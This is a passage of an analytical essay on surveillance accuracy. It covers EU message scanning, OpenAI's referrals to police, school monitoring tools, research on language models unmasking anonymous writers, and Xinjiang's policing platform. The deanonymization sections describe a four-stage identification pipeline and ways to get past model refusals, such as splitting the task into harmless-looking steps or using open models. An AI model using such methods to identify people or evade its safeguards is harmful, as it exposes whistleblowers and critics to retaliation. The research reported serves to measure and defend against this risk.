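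The other 48% were not all software mistakes, because American companies report under American law and their own rules, which can cover pictures that are legal in Germany. The reports also include public posts, not just private messages. But in these cases somebody had looked at the pictures or messages of people who had committed no crime that the German police could identify.

There is much less evidence about what happens after police receive these reports. Irish police received 13,334 reports in 2024. Ireland identified 73 child victims that year and recorded 72 charges and summonses, though these figures are provisional. Sweden's figures are more useful because it is one of only two countries that confirmed their convictions resulted from NCMEC reports. From 2022 to 2024, Sweden received about 63,000 reports and recorded 232 convictions, or one for about every 270 reports. The real yield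 is probably higher, since one offender can generate many reports and some cases were still in progress.

The number of children found matters more than the number of convictions, but it is not known how many were found through the reports. EU countries said they identified 22,473 child victims in 2024. Of these, 19,344 were in Germany, whose figure includes cases unconnected with the internet, and some of the other 3,129 were also found by means other than the reports. The European Commission infers that the reports helped identify a significant number of victims. This is plausible, because Austria, Sweden and a few other countries did trace identified children to such reports.

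The Commission also concluded that it had too little data to determine whether the scanning was proportionate, but added that there were "no indications" that it was not. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the scanning, attacks this reasoning in *Chat control evaluation report*. He is right that missing data cannot count in the program's favor, though they do not count against it either. Companies are partly responsible for the gap. Meta, for example, calculated its 2024 error rate of 0.12% from the items it restored after appeals, so the figure leaves out people who were wrongly flagged but never appealed.

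### The European rules in late 2026

EU privacy law forbids companies to monitor messages without users' consent. From 2021, a temporary exception let them scan voluntarily for child abuse. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exception lapsed on April 3.

German police had warned that reports of child abuse would fall drastically if the law allowing companies to scan private messages lapsed. After it lapsed, police still received more than 500 reports a day and could not link a slight decline to the end of the law, according to official answers cited in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026). Meister concludes that the law was unnecessary. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would keep scanning on other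 legal grounds, so the lapse provides little evidence of how many reports would remain if the companies stopped.

In July the EU adopted a new exception, which lasts until April 3, 2028. It does not apply to end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt. From February 2027, companies that use the exception must publish their hits, error rates and false positives, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026).

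Negotiators are meanwhile working on a permanent law, which critics call "Chat Control". The Commission's 2022 proposal included scanning encrypted messages, but negotiators have provisionally dropped this. They still disagree about voluntary scanning of everything else. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known abuse pictures, new ones and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament would allow searches only for known pictures, and only among specific users. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) adds that Parliament wants a judge to approve each search. Parliament's version would cause far fewer false alarms, because matching the fingerprints of known pictures is more accurate than detecting new pictures or grooming, and because abuse is more common among people already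 under suspicion. It would also miss new pictures and all offenders who are not already suspected.

The negotiators had planned to finish on December 8, 2026. Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that six days before that date they still had not agreed on important points.

### The dispute over encryption

Child-protection groups worry that encryption will hide most abuse from any scan. NCMEC reports concerning the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, and NCMEC attributes part of the worldwide decline in reports to encryption. ECLAG (2025), a coalition of such groups, argues that detection is accurate and that over 200 companies already use it. Removing old pictures also helps victims, who otherwise know that strangers are still sharing a record of their abuse.

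Cryptographers reply that if only the recipient can read a message, no company can check what is in it. The one apparent way around this is client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone checks a picture before encrypting it. In the 2021 paper *Bugs in Our Pockets*, leading security researchers argued that this amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The scanning leaves the encryption intact but reveals the content to someone else whenever the software reports a match. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning shortly before the December negotiations, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026).

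Fingerprint-matching software finds whatever is on its list, so a government that could add the fingerprint of a protest leaflet could find everyone who shared the leaflet. Users could not check for this, because the list has to be secret. An operator could repurpose a language model just by changing its instructions. ECLAG argues that detection software would be very difficult to repurpose and compares it to a metal detector, which responds only to metal. That comparison is wrong, at least for fingerprint matching. ECLAG has a stronger argument in legal oversight, which can limit what goes on the list.

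Attackers can also cause false matches that would almost never happen by accident. In 2021 researchers extracted NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash, from the company's software and soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Apple later abandoned its plan to scan pictures on users' phones.

### How a chatbot conversation reaches the police

OpenAI's computers have to process ChatGPT conversations, so the conversations are not end-to-end encrypted and the company can monitor all of them. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its automated systems look for users who seem to be planning to hurt someone and send their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may tell the police.

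The threshold for reporting a user to the police became a public issue after one of Canada's deadliest mass shootings, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations and reportedly banned the account months earlier, but had not told the police. The company said it had considered telling them but had seen no credible or imminent plan.

Victims' families and the province have sued OpenAI. Some of the lawsuits allege that employees recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. It has refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). It is also contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce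 documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*). Outsiders therefore cannot judge how clear the warning was.

Soon after the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police. A user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time, and under the new rules the company would have reported this account. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), OpenAI said in an October 30 post that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. The company also announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and respond more cautiously to users whose recent chats contain warning signs. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), published before the October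 30 post, British Columbia's lawsuit disputes that the company has delivered the reforms it promised.

### Why a missed warning looks obvious afterward

After an attack, investigators start with the attacker and work back to the alarming conversation. Nobody does this for users who wrote similar things and then hurt no one. Their conversations stay in the company's files, so the public sees the warning that was right without seeing the similar conversations that would have been false alarms.

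Suppose 10,000 users a year alarm OpenAI's reviewers to the same degree, and five of them go on to attack someone. Those five users' conversations will later look like missed warnings, but before the attacks, each of the 10,000 users had only a 1 in 2,000 chance of becoming an attacker. People can easily confuse this figure with the share of attackers who wrote something alarming, which is 100% in this example.

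Reporting such users to the police may still be justified, depending on how the police respond and what they already know. A chance to prevent a school shooting might justify two thousand short, polite police visits, but not two thousand armed raids, some of which would end badly. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had been to the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had once removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI would have added to what they already knew, making it much stronger evidence than the same report about a stranger.

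Hindsight is also a weaker excuse if, as the families allege, employees singled out this account at the time and urged the company to call the police. In that case, the account should be compared with the others for which employees did the same. There may have been very few of those, and a much larger share of them may have been dangerous.

OpenAI could supply most of the missing numbers. It knows how many accounts it has banned for violent content and how many of those it did not report. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the figure of 200 has no such baseline. It could represent nearly all of the alarming accounts or one in a hundred. The company plans to publish regular safety reports from early 2027. Even with a complete report, nobody could know which of the people the police visited would otherwise have attacked.

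### What schools found when they counted

Thousands of American schools pay for software that monitors students' school accounts for signs of violence, bullying or self-harm. One of the best-known products, Gaggle, can read emails, documents and calendar entries. It alerted the school district of Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, according to an Associated Press investigation that Fortune (2025) published. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework.

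Precision was therefore a little over one third. That is far better than any search for terrorists could achieve, because unhappy teenagers are much more common. It is less impressive because, according to the AI Incident Database, Gaggle says trained staff remove false positives before alerting a school. Those reviewers can read the flagged essay, but they don't know, as a teacher would, that it was an assignment.

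In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students in a year, about 10% of the district's enrollment and about one in four students at one arts school, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. A counselor at another school, Skyview High, defended even the false alarms because they gave her a reason to meet students she did not know. That is sensible if an alert leads to a conversation with a counselor. But neither district's figures include the students in danger whom the software missed, so they cannot show that it made anyone safer.

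An alert can also lead to an arrest. In Tennessee, a school's monitoring software flagged an offensive joke about killing people that a 13-year-old girl had made in an online chat after her classmates had been teasing her. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence. Her mother told the Associated Press that police arrested the girl the same morning, questioned and strip-searched her, and kept her in a cell overnight.

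## Language models that identify anonymous writers

On a public forum, an investigator often has only a username. Linking it to a person could take hours of skilled work, but language models can now do it in minutes. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how often the models succeed and how often they name the wrong person.

In one experiment, the researchers gave an AI agent with web search a description of a person, based on that person's posts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 users (67%). It named the wrong person for 25 and gave no name for nearly all the others, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

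### How the researchers knew the right answers

The researchers chose Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, which show a person's real name and career. With truly anonymous accounts, they could not have checked the agent's answers, and identifying the owners would have harmed them. A language model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts but left in details such as employers, cities and hobbies. The agent then had to find the LinkedIn page that each account had linked to.

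For larger tests, the researchers split each Reddit user's history into two parts and treated the parts as if they were two people's accounts. This gave them thousands of account pairs, each known to come from one person.

The researchers also tested the agent on one set of genuinely anonymous texts, interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with names removed. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists tested. The researchers judged nine of the names correct but had no way to confirm this.

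### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The agent depended on commercial search engines, so the researchers could not control how many candidates it considered. They built a second system for that purpose, with four stages:

1. Extract: a language model reads someone's posts and summarizes what they reveal, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. Search: software converts each summary into a list of numbers, much like a face template, and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
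3. Reason: a language model compares the details of the best candidates, up to 100 of them, and picks the likeliest.
4. Calibrate: the system scores its confidence in each match and gives no answer below a chosen threshold.

The researchers compared this with a method from 2008, which matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews by looking for rare films in common. They adapted it to each new task and set both methods to a precision of 99%:

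| Task | Candidates | Recall, older method | Recall, language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a LinkedIn user's Hacker News account | 89,000 | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Link a Reddit user's earlier and later comments | 10,000 | 0.2% | 38.4% |
| Link a Reddit user's film reviews in different forums | 9,781 | 0% | 2.8% |

(For the first task, the paper also gives a recall of 33.0% in its analysis of pool sizes, which is still hundreds of times the older method's.)

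Reasoning made the biggest difference in the first task. Without it, recall was only 4.4%, because the right account was often among the most similar ones but not ranked first.

The film task was much harder because the system had only people's opinions of films to work with, and almost half of the users had mentioned only one film in both places. Recall was higher for users who had mentioned more films in both, at 17% for those with ten or more.

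A larger pool contains more lookalikes, as in face searches, but this lowered recall surprisingly little. When the pool of Hacker News accounts grew from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2%. The researchers extended this trend to estimate a recall of about 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. The second estimate is little more than a guess, because it is for a pool over a thousand times larger than any they tested.

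### When most people have no match

In all these results, everyone the system looked for really did have an account in the pool. In practice, most LinkedIn users have probably never posted on Hacker News, and the right answer for them is no answer. Lermen and colleagues therefore worked out how precision depends on the prior chance that a match exists. In the notation used earlier for terrorists, their formula is:

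precision = r·b / (r·b + m·b + f·(1−b))

Here b is the share of searches that have a match, and r is recall. The new term, m, is the share of searches with a match in which the system picks the wrong account. The false positive rate, f, is the share of searches without a match in which it picks any account.

The first row of the table shows a recall of 45.1% at 99% precision. If every search has a match, m is 45.1% divided by 99, or about 0.46%. Suppose that f is also 0.46% and that only one search in 100 has a match. In 10,000 searches, the system then finds 45 of the 100 matches and gives about 46 wrong answers, nearly all for people who have no account. Precision falls from 99% to about 50%. If only one search in 10,000 has a match, precision falls to about 1%.

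Assuming that f equals m probably makes the system look more accurate than it is. The right account usually ranks above the lookalikes when it is in the pool, so when it is missing, the best lookalike has less competition and a better chance of passing the threshold.

But an attacker who expects few matches can raise the threshold. The researchers tested this on the Reddit histories they had split by date, adding 5,000 users who had no match and leaving out the final calibration stage. They report that recall at 90% precision never fell below 9%, even if only one search in 10,000 had a match.

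The test was too small to establish that precision would be 90% rather than close to 1%. To reach 90% with so few matches, the system can give only about one wrong answer per million searches, so the estimate implies that it gave no answer for any of the 5,000 users without a match. That is an excellent result, but the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,700, which would make precision about 1.5%. The researchers warn that such estimates vary widely when matches are rare. If one search in 100 has a match, the same calculation gives a precision of roughly 60% or more, so their optimism is better founded for less extreme cases.

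The prior chance that the writer is among the candidates depends on who is searching. If a company wants to know which of its 500 employees wrote an anonymous review, the writer is probably on its list. A police force that checks every pseudonymous account in a country against one professional network will mostly be looking for people who aren't on that network. Governments can raise the chance by adding databases, including personal data they buy from brokers.

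### How typical the test subjects were

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so even with the link removed, their posts probably reveal more than those of someone who fears being found. The researchers accept that the recall they measured may be too high for this reason, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other users.

If recall falls and the rate of wrong answers stays the same, precision falls too. Suppose that recall drops from 45.1% to 4.5% among careful users, while the system still gives wrong answers in 0.46% of searches. Precision then falls from 99% to 91%, even if every user has a match.

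Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, used a more typical sample. They tried to identify the people behind all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published, most of them with ordinary workers rather than scientists. They counted a match only if repeated searches produced the same name, which left 43 matches, or 3.4%. Some of these may be wrong, since a model can repeat a mistake. But more people may be identifiable than they found, because they mostly used a small, cheap model.

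### Newer models can recognize a single text

The models in the February experiments, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, are no longer the best available. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument, April 2026) that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, named her as the author of 125 words from an unpublished draft without searching the web. It also identified her from a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. Piper has published a great deal, but Stevens (2026), a much less prominent blogger, found in *Claude knows who you are* that the method worked on his writing too.

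In the autumn, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) ran a systematic test, reported in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They gave models one text at a time, with no web search and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the writers of 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews for a machine learning conference held in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote each one had ever been public, so the model could not simply have memorized the answers. On a sample of the reviews, it correctly named the writers of 76% when given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers.

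Fable 5.2 also found the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier, had managed 17%.

These models recognize people whose writing they have seen in training. Fable 5.2 correctly identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum in the past year, compared with 2% for users who had not posted there. The training data therefore makes people who have written a lot in public easier to identify, although nobody compiled it for that purpose.

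Writing style is only part of what identifies an author. In a small test with 34 new research papers, Opus 5.5 could name an author for 12% of the papers from a few keywords, 53% from the title and abstract, and 76% from the full text. Much of its success came from matching topics to the researchers who work on them.

### Whom the models name by mistake

Piper also tried passages by friends who publish little under their own names. The model failed to identify them, but it repeatedly named other people in the same circle, who presumably share some habits of speech. An employer or police officer who took such an answer seriously would suspect someone who knew the real author, which could make the mistake more convincing.

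Confidence scores filter out many of these errors. When Fable 5.2 put its confidence at 25% or more, 87% of its answers were right, according to Desai and colleagues. That figure depends on whose texts are in the sample and would probably be lower with fewer well-known writers. Wen and Li tested 15 model configurations on invented interviews based on real people. Of the names that the models gave with high confidence, 90% were right for professors but only 48% for actors. A professor's research topic can be nearly unique, while dozens of actors appear in the same film.

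Someone could also cause a false match on purpose, for example by publishing a threat in a critic's style to get the critic into trouble. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users it knew well and could already recognize from their real comments. When shown the imitations, the model attributed at least one to the imitated user in 45% of cases.

As with face searches, a useful check relies on different evidence, such as whether the suspect could have known what the text reveals or was somewhere else when the author posted it.

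### From hours of work to a few dollars

Lermen and colleagues argue that the main change is in cost, not skill. Their models used clues that a good investigator would also notice, such as an employer mentioned in one post and a hometown in another. An investigator who needed four hours per person would take about eight months of full-time work to get through the 338 Hacker News users. Running the agent on all of them cost between about $340 and $1,350.

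Most pseudonymous writers had relied, without thinking about it, on the expense of identifying them. A determined searcher could have found them, but few were worth the trouble. Privacy scholars call this protection practical obscurity, and it disappears when a search costs less than a cup of coffee. The same kind of search could also reveal names that an agency has masked in its own intelligence reports.

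The argument about cost fits the February results well but the later ones less well, since no human investigator could read an anonymous review and pick its author from thousands of researchers without looking anything up. Earlier work had also shown signs of growing skill. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original Netflix attack with only two film ratings. GPT-5 found the right person among 1,000 users 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older, specialized method. Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the older method, so the advantage was not yet general.

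### What still protects a writer

Websites can make large searches more expensive by limiting how much user data anyone can download. Lermen, in *Large-Scale Online Deanonymization with LLMs*, calls this the most effective short-term measure. Download limits don't affect copies that others already have, and deleting old posts doesn't remove what a model has learned from them.

AI companies can train their models to refuse to identify anonymous writers, but so far this has been a weak defense. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, the Claude models refused most often, but for fewer than 2% of texts. An attacker can also split the work into steps that look harmless, such as summarizing a profile and ranking a list, or use an open model, which can run without any company monitoring it.

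Instructions to protect privacy work better when the operator wants the model to follow them. In Wen and Li's tests on interviews that were relatively easy to identify, such an instruction cut the average success rate from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where agents given the instruction withheld the name, they had already found it in their search results, where an operator who kept the logs could read it. Such instructions can also make a model less useful. In one of Ko and colleagues' tests, a similar instruction reduced the share of legitimate analysis that Claude 4.5 completed from nearly all to less than half.

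The remaining option is to change the text. Removing names and other obvious identifiers barely helped in Wen and Li's tests, where at least one model still identified 85% of the interviewees. Replacing revealing details with false ones lowered the average success rate to 34%, but a witness or whistleblower can hardly publish false details. Desai and colleagues found that having another AI model paraphrase Reddit comments, which changes the style but keeps the facts, reduced Opus 5.5's success rate only from 17% to 10%.

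Letting an AI write the whole text hides the author much better. The models identified the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of journal reviews that a detector had labeled as AI-generated, whereas Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer for 28% of the rest. But the writer then has to trust the AI company, because prompts also have a recognizable style. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), software linked at least one anonymized conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of users in a collection of programming chats, but for only about 10% of users in a collection of general chats. The software was set to accept 10% of false matches, which is far too many for searching millions of customers but could be acceptable for comparing a few suspects.

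## China: surveillance of dissent and the survival of regimes

A government that wants to silence its critics can use nearly all the techniques described so far, including models that identify anonymous writers. Finding critics is also statistically easier than finding terrorists, because critics are much more common. The best-documented case is Xinjiang, a region in northwestern China where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. There is good evidence of what surveillance did to people there. It is less clear whether surveillance also entrenches a regime, that is, makes it harder to remove by election, revolt or defection.

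### What the Xinjiang platform flags

Police in Xinjiang use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that collects data on everyone in the region and sends officers to investigate the people it flags. In early 2018 Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's phone app and hired a security company to reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* describes the results.

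The platform receives data from street cameras, checkpoints, the entrances of housing estates and schools, and "wifi sniffers" that record the phones and computers near them. It also monitors electricity use, visits to gas stations and parcel deliveries. Officials enter much of the rest by hand when they visit people's homes or stop them in the street. The app has fields for a person's height, blood type, car color, bank account, relatives, and religious and political status, and links this information to the person's identity card number.

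Most of the behavior the platform flags is legal. People come under suspicion if they use more electricity than normal, carry a phone registered to someone else, stay abroad "for too long" or leave their home area without police permission. One entry reads "not socializing with neighbors, often avoiding using the front door". The app lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and marks 36 types of people for special attention. It also prompts officers to investigate the relatives of anyone who has obtained a new phone number. Human Rights Watch concluded that finding real terrorists did not seem to be a central goal.

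Little of this requires AI. Much of the platform seems to follow simple rules, such as "if the driver is not the car's registered owner, investigate", although Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system, which may do more. These rules produced an enormous number of flags that officials had to follow up. One official complained that colleagues had worked so hard that "their eyes are so tired and reddened". They could not easily slow down, because the app scored their performance and the authorities detained officials they considered disloyal.

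### One week in June 2017

A leaked document shows what happened to the people on the list. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that from June 19 to 25, 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang. It also gives the results of the officers' checks:

| What happened | People | Share of those flagged |
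|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Put under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Detained as criminal suspects | 706 | 2.9% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

"Education and training" meant the camps where the government was holding up to a million people without trial, according to credible estimates cited by Human Rights Watch. China's ambassador to Britain called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to The Daily Beast's *China Leaked Memos Reveal Operating Manual for Mass Detention of Uighur Muslims*. But an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents told the ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published the leak, that the documents matched every official template he had seen.

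The bulletin has no category for people whom the officers cleared. Even if they cleared all 419 people not accounted for, they cleared fewer than 2 in 100. (The number not accounted for may be slightly larger, since the English translation's figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612.) Google's reviewers rejected an even smaller share of the pictures flagged by fingerprint matching, but they were checking for copies of known abuse pictures. The officers in Xinjiang were supposed to decide whether people who had used a foreign messaging app or too much electricity were dangerous.

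Nearly all the problems that officers reported with the list concerned identity. Some people had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some of the people flagged were dead and other people were using their papers. The committee called people who were difficult to check "risks within risks" and ordered officers to pursue them, rather than treating these problems as errors in the data. The rules were gentler for civil servants, but even those whom officers cleared of wrongdoing had to write a guarantee.

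### When the state defines the offense

The precision of this list depends almost entirely on what counts as a target. It was about 3% if the targets were people the police would detain as criminal suspects, and about 98% if they were people the authorities wanted to detain or monitor for any reason.

The second figure is high because the authorities decided both whom to flag and who was guilty. According to The Daily Beast, another leaked document showed that the platform had flagged 1.8 million people simply for having a certain file-sharing app. If having the app is the offense, everyone the software finds with it is a true positive. Better software would find more such people, and the authorities would send more of them to camps. Lavender's reportedly loose definition of a militant raised a similar problem.

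"False positive" still applies to cases of mistaken identity. It also applies if the government really wants to find people who would resist it, because then sending a loyal shopkeeper to a camp is a mistake by the government's own standard, even though its records would list the shopkeeper as a success.

Checks also fail in this way in democracies. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems, including the Xinjiang platform, Lavender and London's facial recognition vans. They found the features that enable authoritarian practices in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations; they had expected these features to differ sharply between types of regime. The features include the use of administrative data for law enforcement and political punishment, and staff who do not follow the rules meant to keep the system under human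 control. In Xinjiang, officers did investigate the people the platform flagged, but they had more to fear from showing leniency than from detaining an innocent person.

### Whether surveillance leads to more arrests and less unrest

Political scientists and economists have used the uneven spread of surveillance across China to estimate its effects. In *To Repress or to Co-opt*, Xu (2020) considers a dictator facing radicals, who would organize a protest, and moderates, who might join one. Both groups hide their opinions, so the dictator cannot tell them apart. The dictator can still spend on welfare and public services, which keeps the moderates content and leaves the radicals without followers, but this is expensive because everyone benefits. If surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper. Xu therefore predicts that surveillance leads to more arrests and less generous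 public spending.

To test this, he compared changes in counties that had completed a police surveillance system with changes over the same years in counties that had not. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effects of permanent differences between places and of nationwide trends. The first phase of the system, the Golden Shield Project, consisted mainly of population databases and tools for tracking identity cards. Counties that had completed it spent 11.6% more on public security than the others. An alternative method, which allows for the possibility that places with more repression built the system sooner, puts the difference at 3.6%. Welfare spending still grew in these counties, but more slowly than elsewhere.

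The second phase put cameras in the streets of about 660 pilot counties. The number of political prisoners there almost doubled relative to other counties, but from a very low level. The average was 0.13 known political prisoners per county each year, and the cameras added about 0.1, or roughly 60 a year across all the pilot counties. The true number is probably higher, because the data come from a US congressional commission's list of known cases. A few dozen arrests could still matter a great deal if they removed the people most able to organize others.

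By 2017 the difference in arrests between pilot counties and the rest had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide. The other counties may also have installed cameras by then, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate them to the rest of the country. More arrests do not show that the police arrested the right people or that the regime became safer.

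Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, came closer to measuring safety. They combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts for facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

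This makes the effect on later unrest hard to measure, because the places that buy the most AI are also the ones with the most unrest. The researchers therefore used variation in the weather, which the police cannot control. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether people in a given prefecture protest too. Weather that usually favors unrest had less effect where the police already owned more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology reduced the effect by about a quarter, and having more cameras as well reduced it by at least half. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no significant difference, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or better-run prefectures.

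The estimate of a quarter is imprecise, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about a half. Only about a quarter of the episodes were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, though the researchers found similar results for each type. The purchases were not random, and a police force that buys facial recognition may also have adopted other methods of control that the study did not measure. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

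### How surveillance could keep a regime in power

Surveillance helps a regime survive most directly by making repression more precise. Suppose a city of 100,000 people has 500 who would organize protests. If the police detain a tenth of the population at random, they detain 10,000 people and catch about 50 organizers. If they instead detain everyone flagged by a test that picks out half of the organizers and 0.5% of everyone else, they detain about 750 people, of whom 250 are organizers. Two thirds of the detainees are still innocent, but the police have caught five times as many organizers with fewer than a tenth of the arrests, and have given far fewer families a reason to hate them.

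Precision also makes fear more effective. People are deterred from dissent by the extra risk of punishment it brings. With the test above, police are almost 50 percentage points more likely to punish a dissident than someone who obeys. If they punished half of the population regardless of what people did, dissent would add no risk.

Wrong flags can still frighten people into obedience if people do not know what causes a flag. A former Xinjiang resident whom Human Rights Watch calls Nurmuhemmet said that police had checked his phone at a traffic stop, and that people did not know which apps or websites counted as unlawful. When the rules are this unclear, the safest response is to avoid anything that might break them. Many people told Human Rights Watch that they no longer said anything of substance when they communicated. Such a system can suppress far more speech than it detects, as long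 as people believe that staying quiet will protect them.

Surveillance can also break up a movement before it has many members. If ten people organize a protest and the police have an independent 30% chance of detecting each one, the chance that all ten escape detection is only about 3% (0.7¹⁰). After finding one member, the police can trace the others through phone records. A government can therefore miss many dissidents and still stop them from acting together. The search for terrorists had to meet a much harder standard, because missing a single attacker could mean a massacre.

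Language models make each part of this cheaper. At the price Lermen and colleagues paid per attempt, a government could try to identify a million pseudonymous critics for a few million dollars. Needing fewer staff may matter more than the money saved, because a dictator has to trust the people doing the surveillance.

### What the Stasi needed, and what it left behind

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, shows how many people it used to take to monitor dissent. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informers, according to BStU, the archive that keeps its files. The country had 16 million inhabitants (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008), so about one person in 57 worked for the Stasi in some way. At the same ratio, China, with 1.4 billion people, would need about 8 million employees and 16.5 million informers.

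Surveillance in Xinjiang still required a large workforce, even with computers. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch people in their homes. That is one official for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region, close to the Stasi's ratio, not counting police. The platform added to the work because it could flag people much faster than anyone could investigate them.

Beraja and colleagues found some evidence that newer technology saves labor. A year after police forces bought facial recognition, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. A language model could replace many of the desk workers too, by reading messages, comparing them with files and writing reports. That would leave fewer people who might warn a friend, leak a document or refuse an order.

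However, the Stasi's size did not save East Germany. Citizens occupied its office in Erfurt on December 4, 1989, and its Berlin headquarters on January 15, 1990. The Stasi had enough information about how unhappy people were. The Soviet Union, whose troops had crushed an uprising in 1953, did not intervene in 1989, and East German leaders did not order a massacre to stop the protests. Better surveillance would have given those leaders more information about the crowds but would not have changed either decision.

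The Stasi did lasting damage to the society it watched. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, measured this damage by comparing counties near the borders between East German districts. The national government set almost all policy, but each district's Stasi office ran its own network, so the number of informers could change at a district border when little else did.

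After reunification, people from counties with more informers trusted strangers less and took less interest in politics. One standard deviation more informers, an increase of over a third of the average, lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations, cut monthly income by 84 euros and raised the share of time spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The effect on trust was small for any one person but lasted long after the informers had gone. This distrust may also help a regime while it is in power, because people who distrust strangers are harder to organize.

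Cameras may damage social trust less than informants do, because they don't rely on people spying on their friends. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, tested this in an experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital and in-person surveillance discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance did less damage to students' trust in one another and to the regime's legitimacy. If that holds outside universities, a modern dictatorship could get much of the Stasi's deterrent effect with less of this damage. Students' answers about hypothetical surveillance are weak evidence for that conclusion, though Xu also found support in a national survey.

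### What rulers still cannot see

A serious objection is that repression spoils the data surveillance depends on, which the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the "authoritarian data problem". People who fear punishment do not write what they think, so their posts give a model few examples of real dissent to learn from. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression before. The loss was larger during crises, when people suddenly reveal their true preferences, and more data did not easily fix it, according to an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes* (2023). This would make the software least reliable in a crisis, when the regime most needs it.

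Yang also found that regimes can get around the problem by using data from free countries. Yang and Roberts warn in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that such data are valuable for AI that autocracies use for repression. This weakens the objection for modern language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text from around the world. A model trained on decades of open political argument in many languages can probably recognize a sarcastic attack on a leader even if Chinese censors deleted every earlier example.

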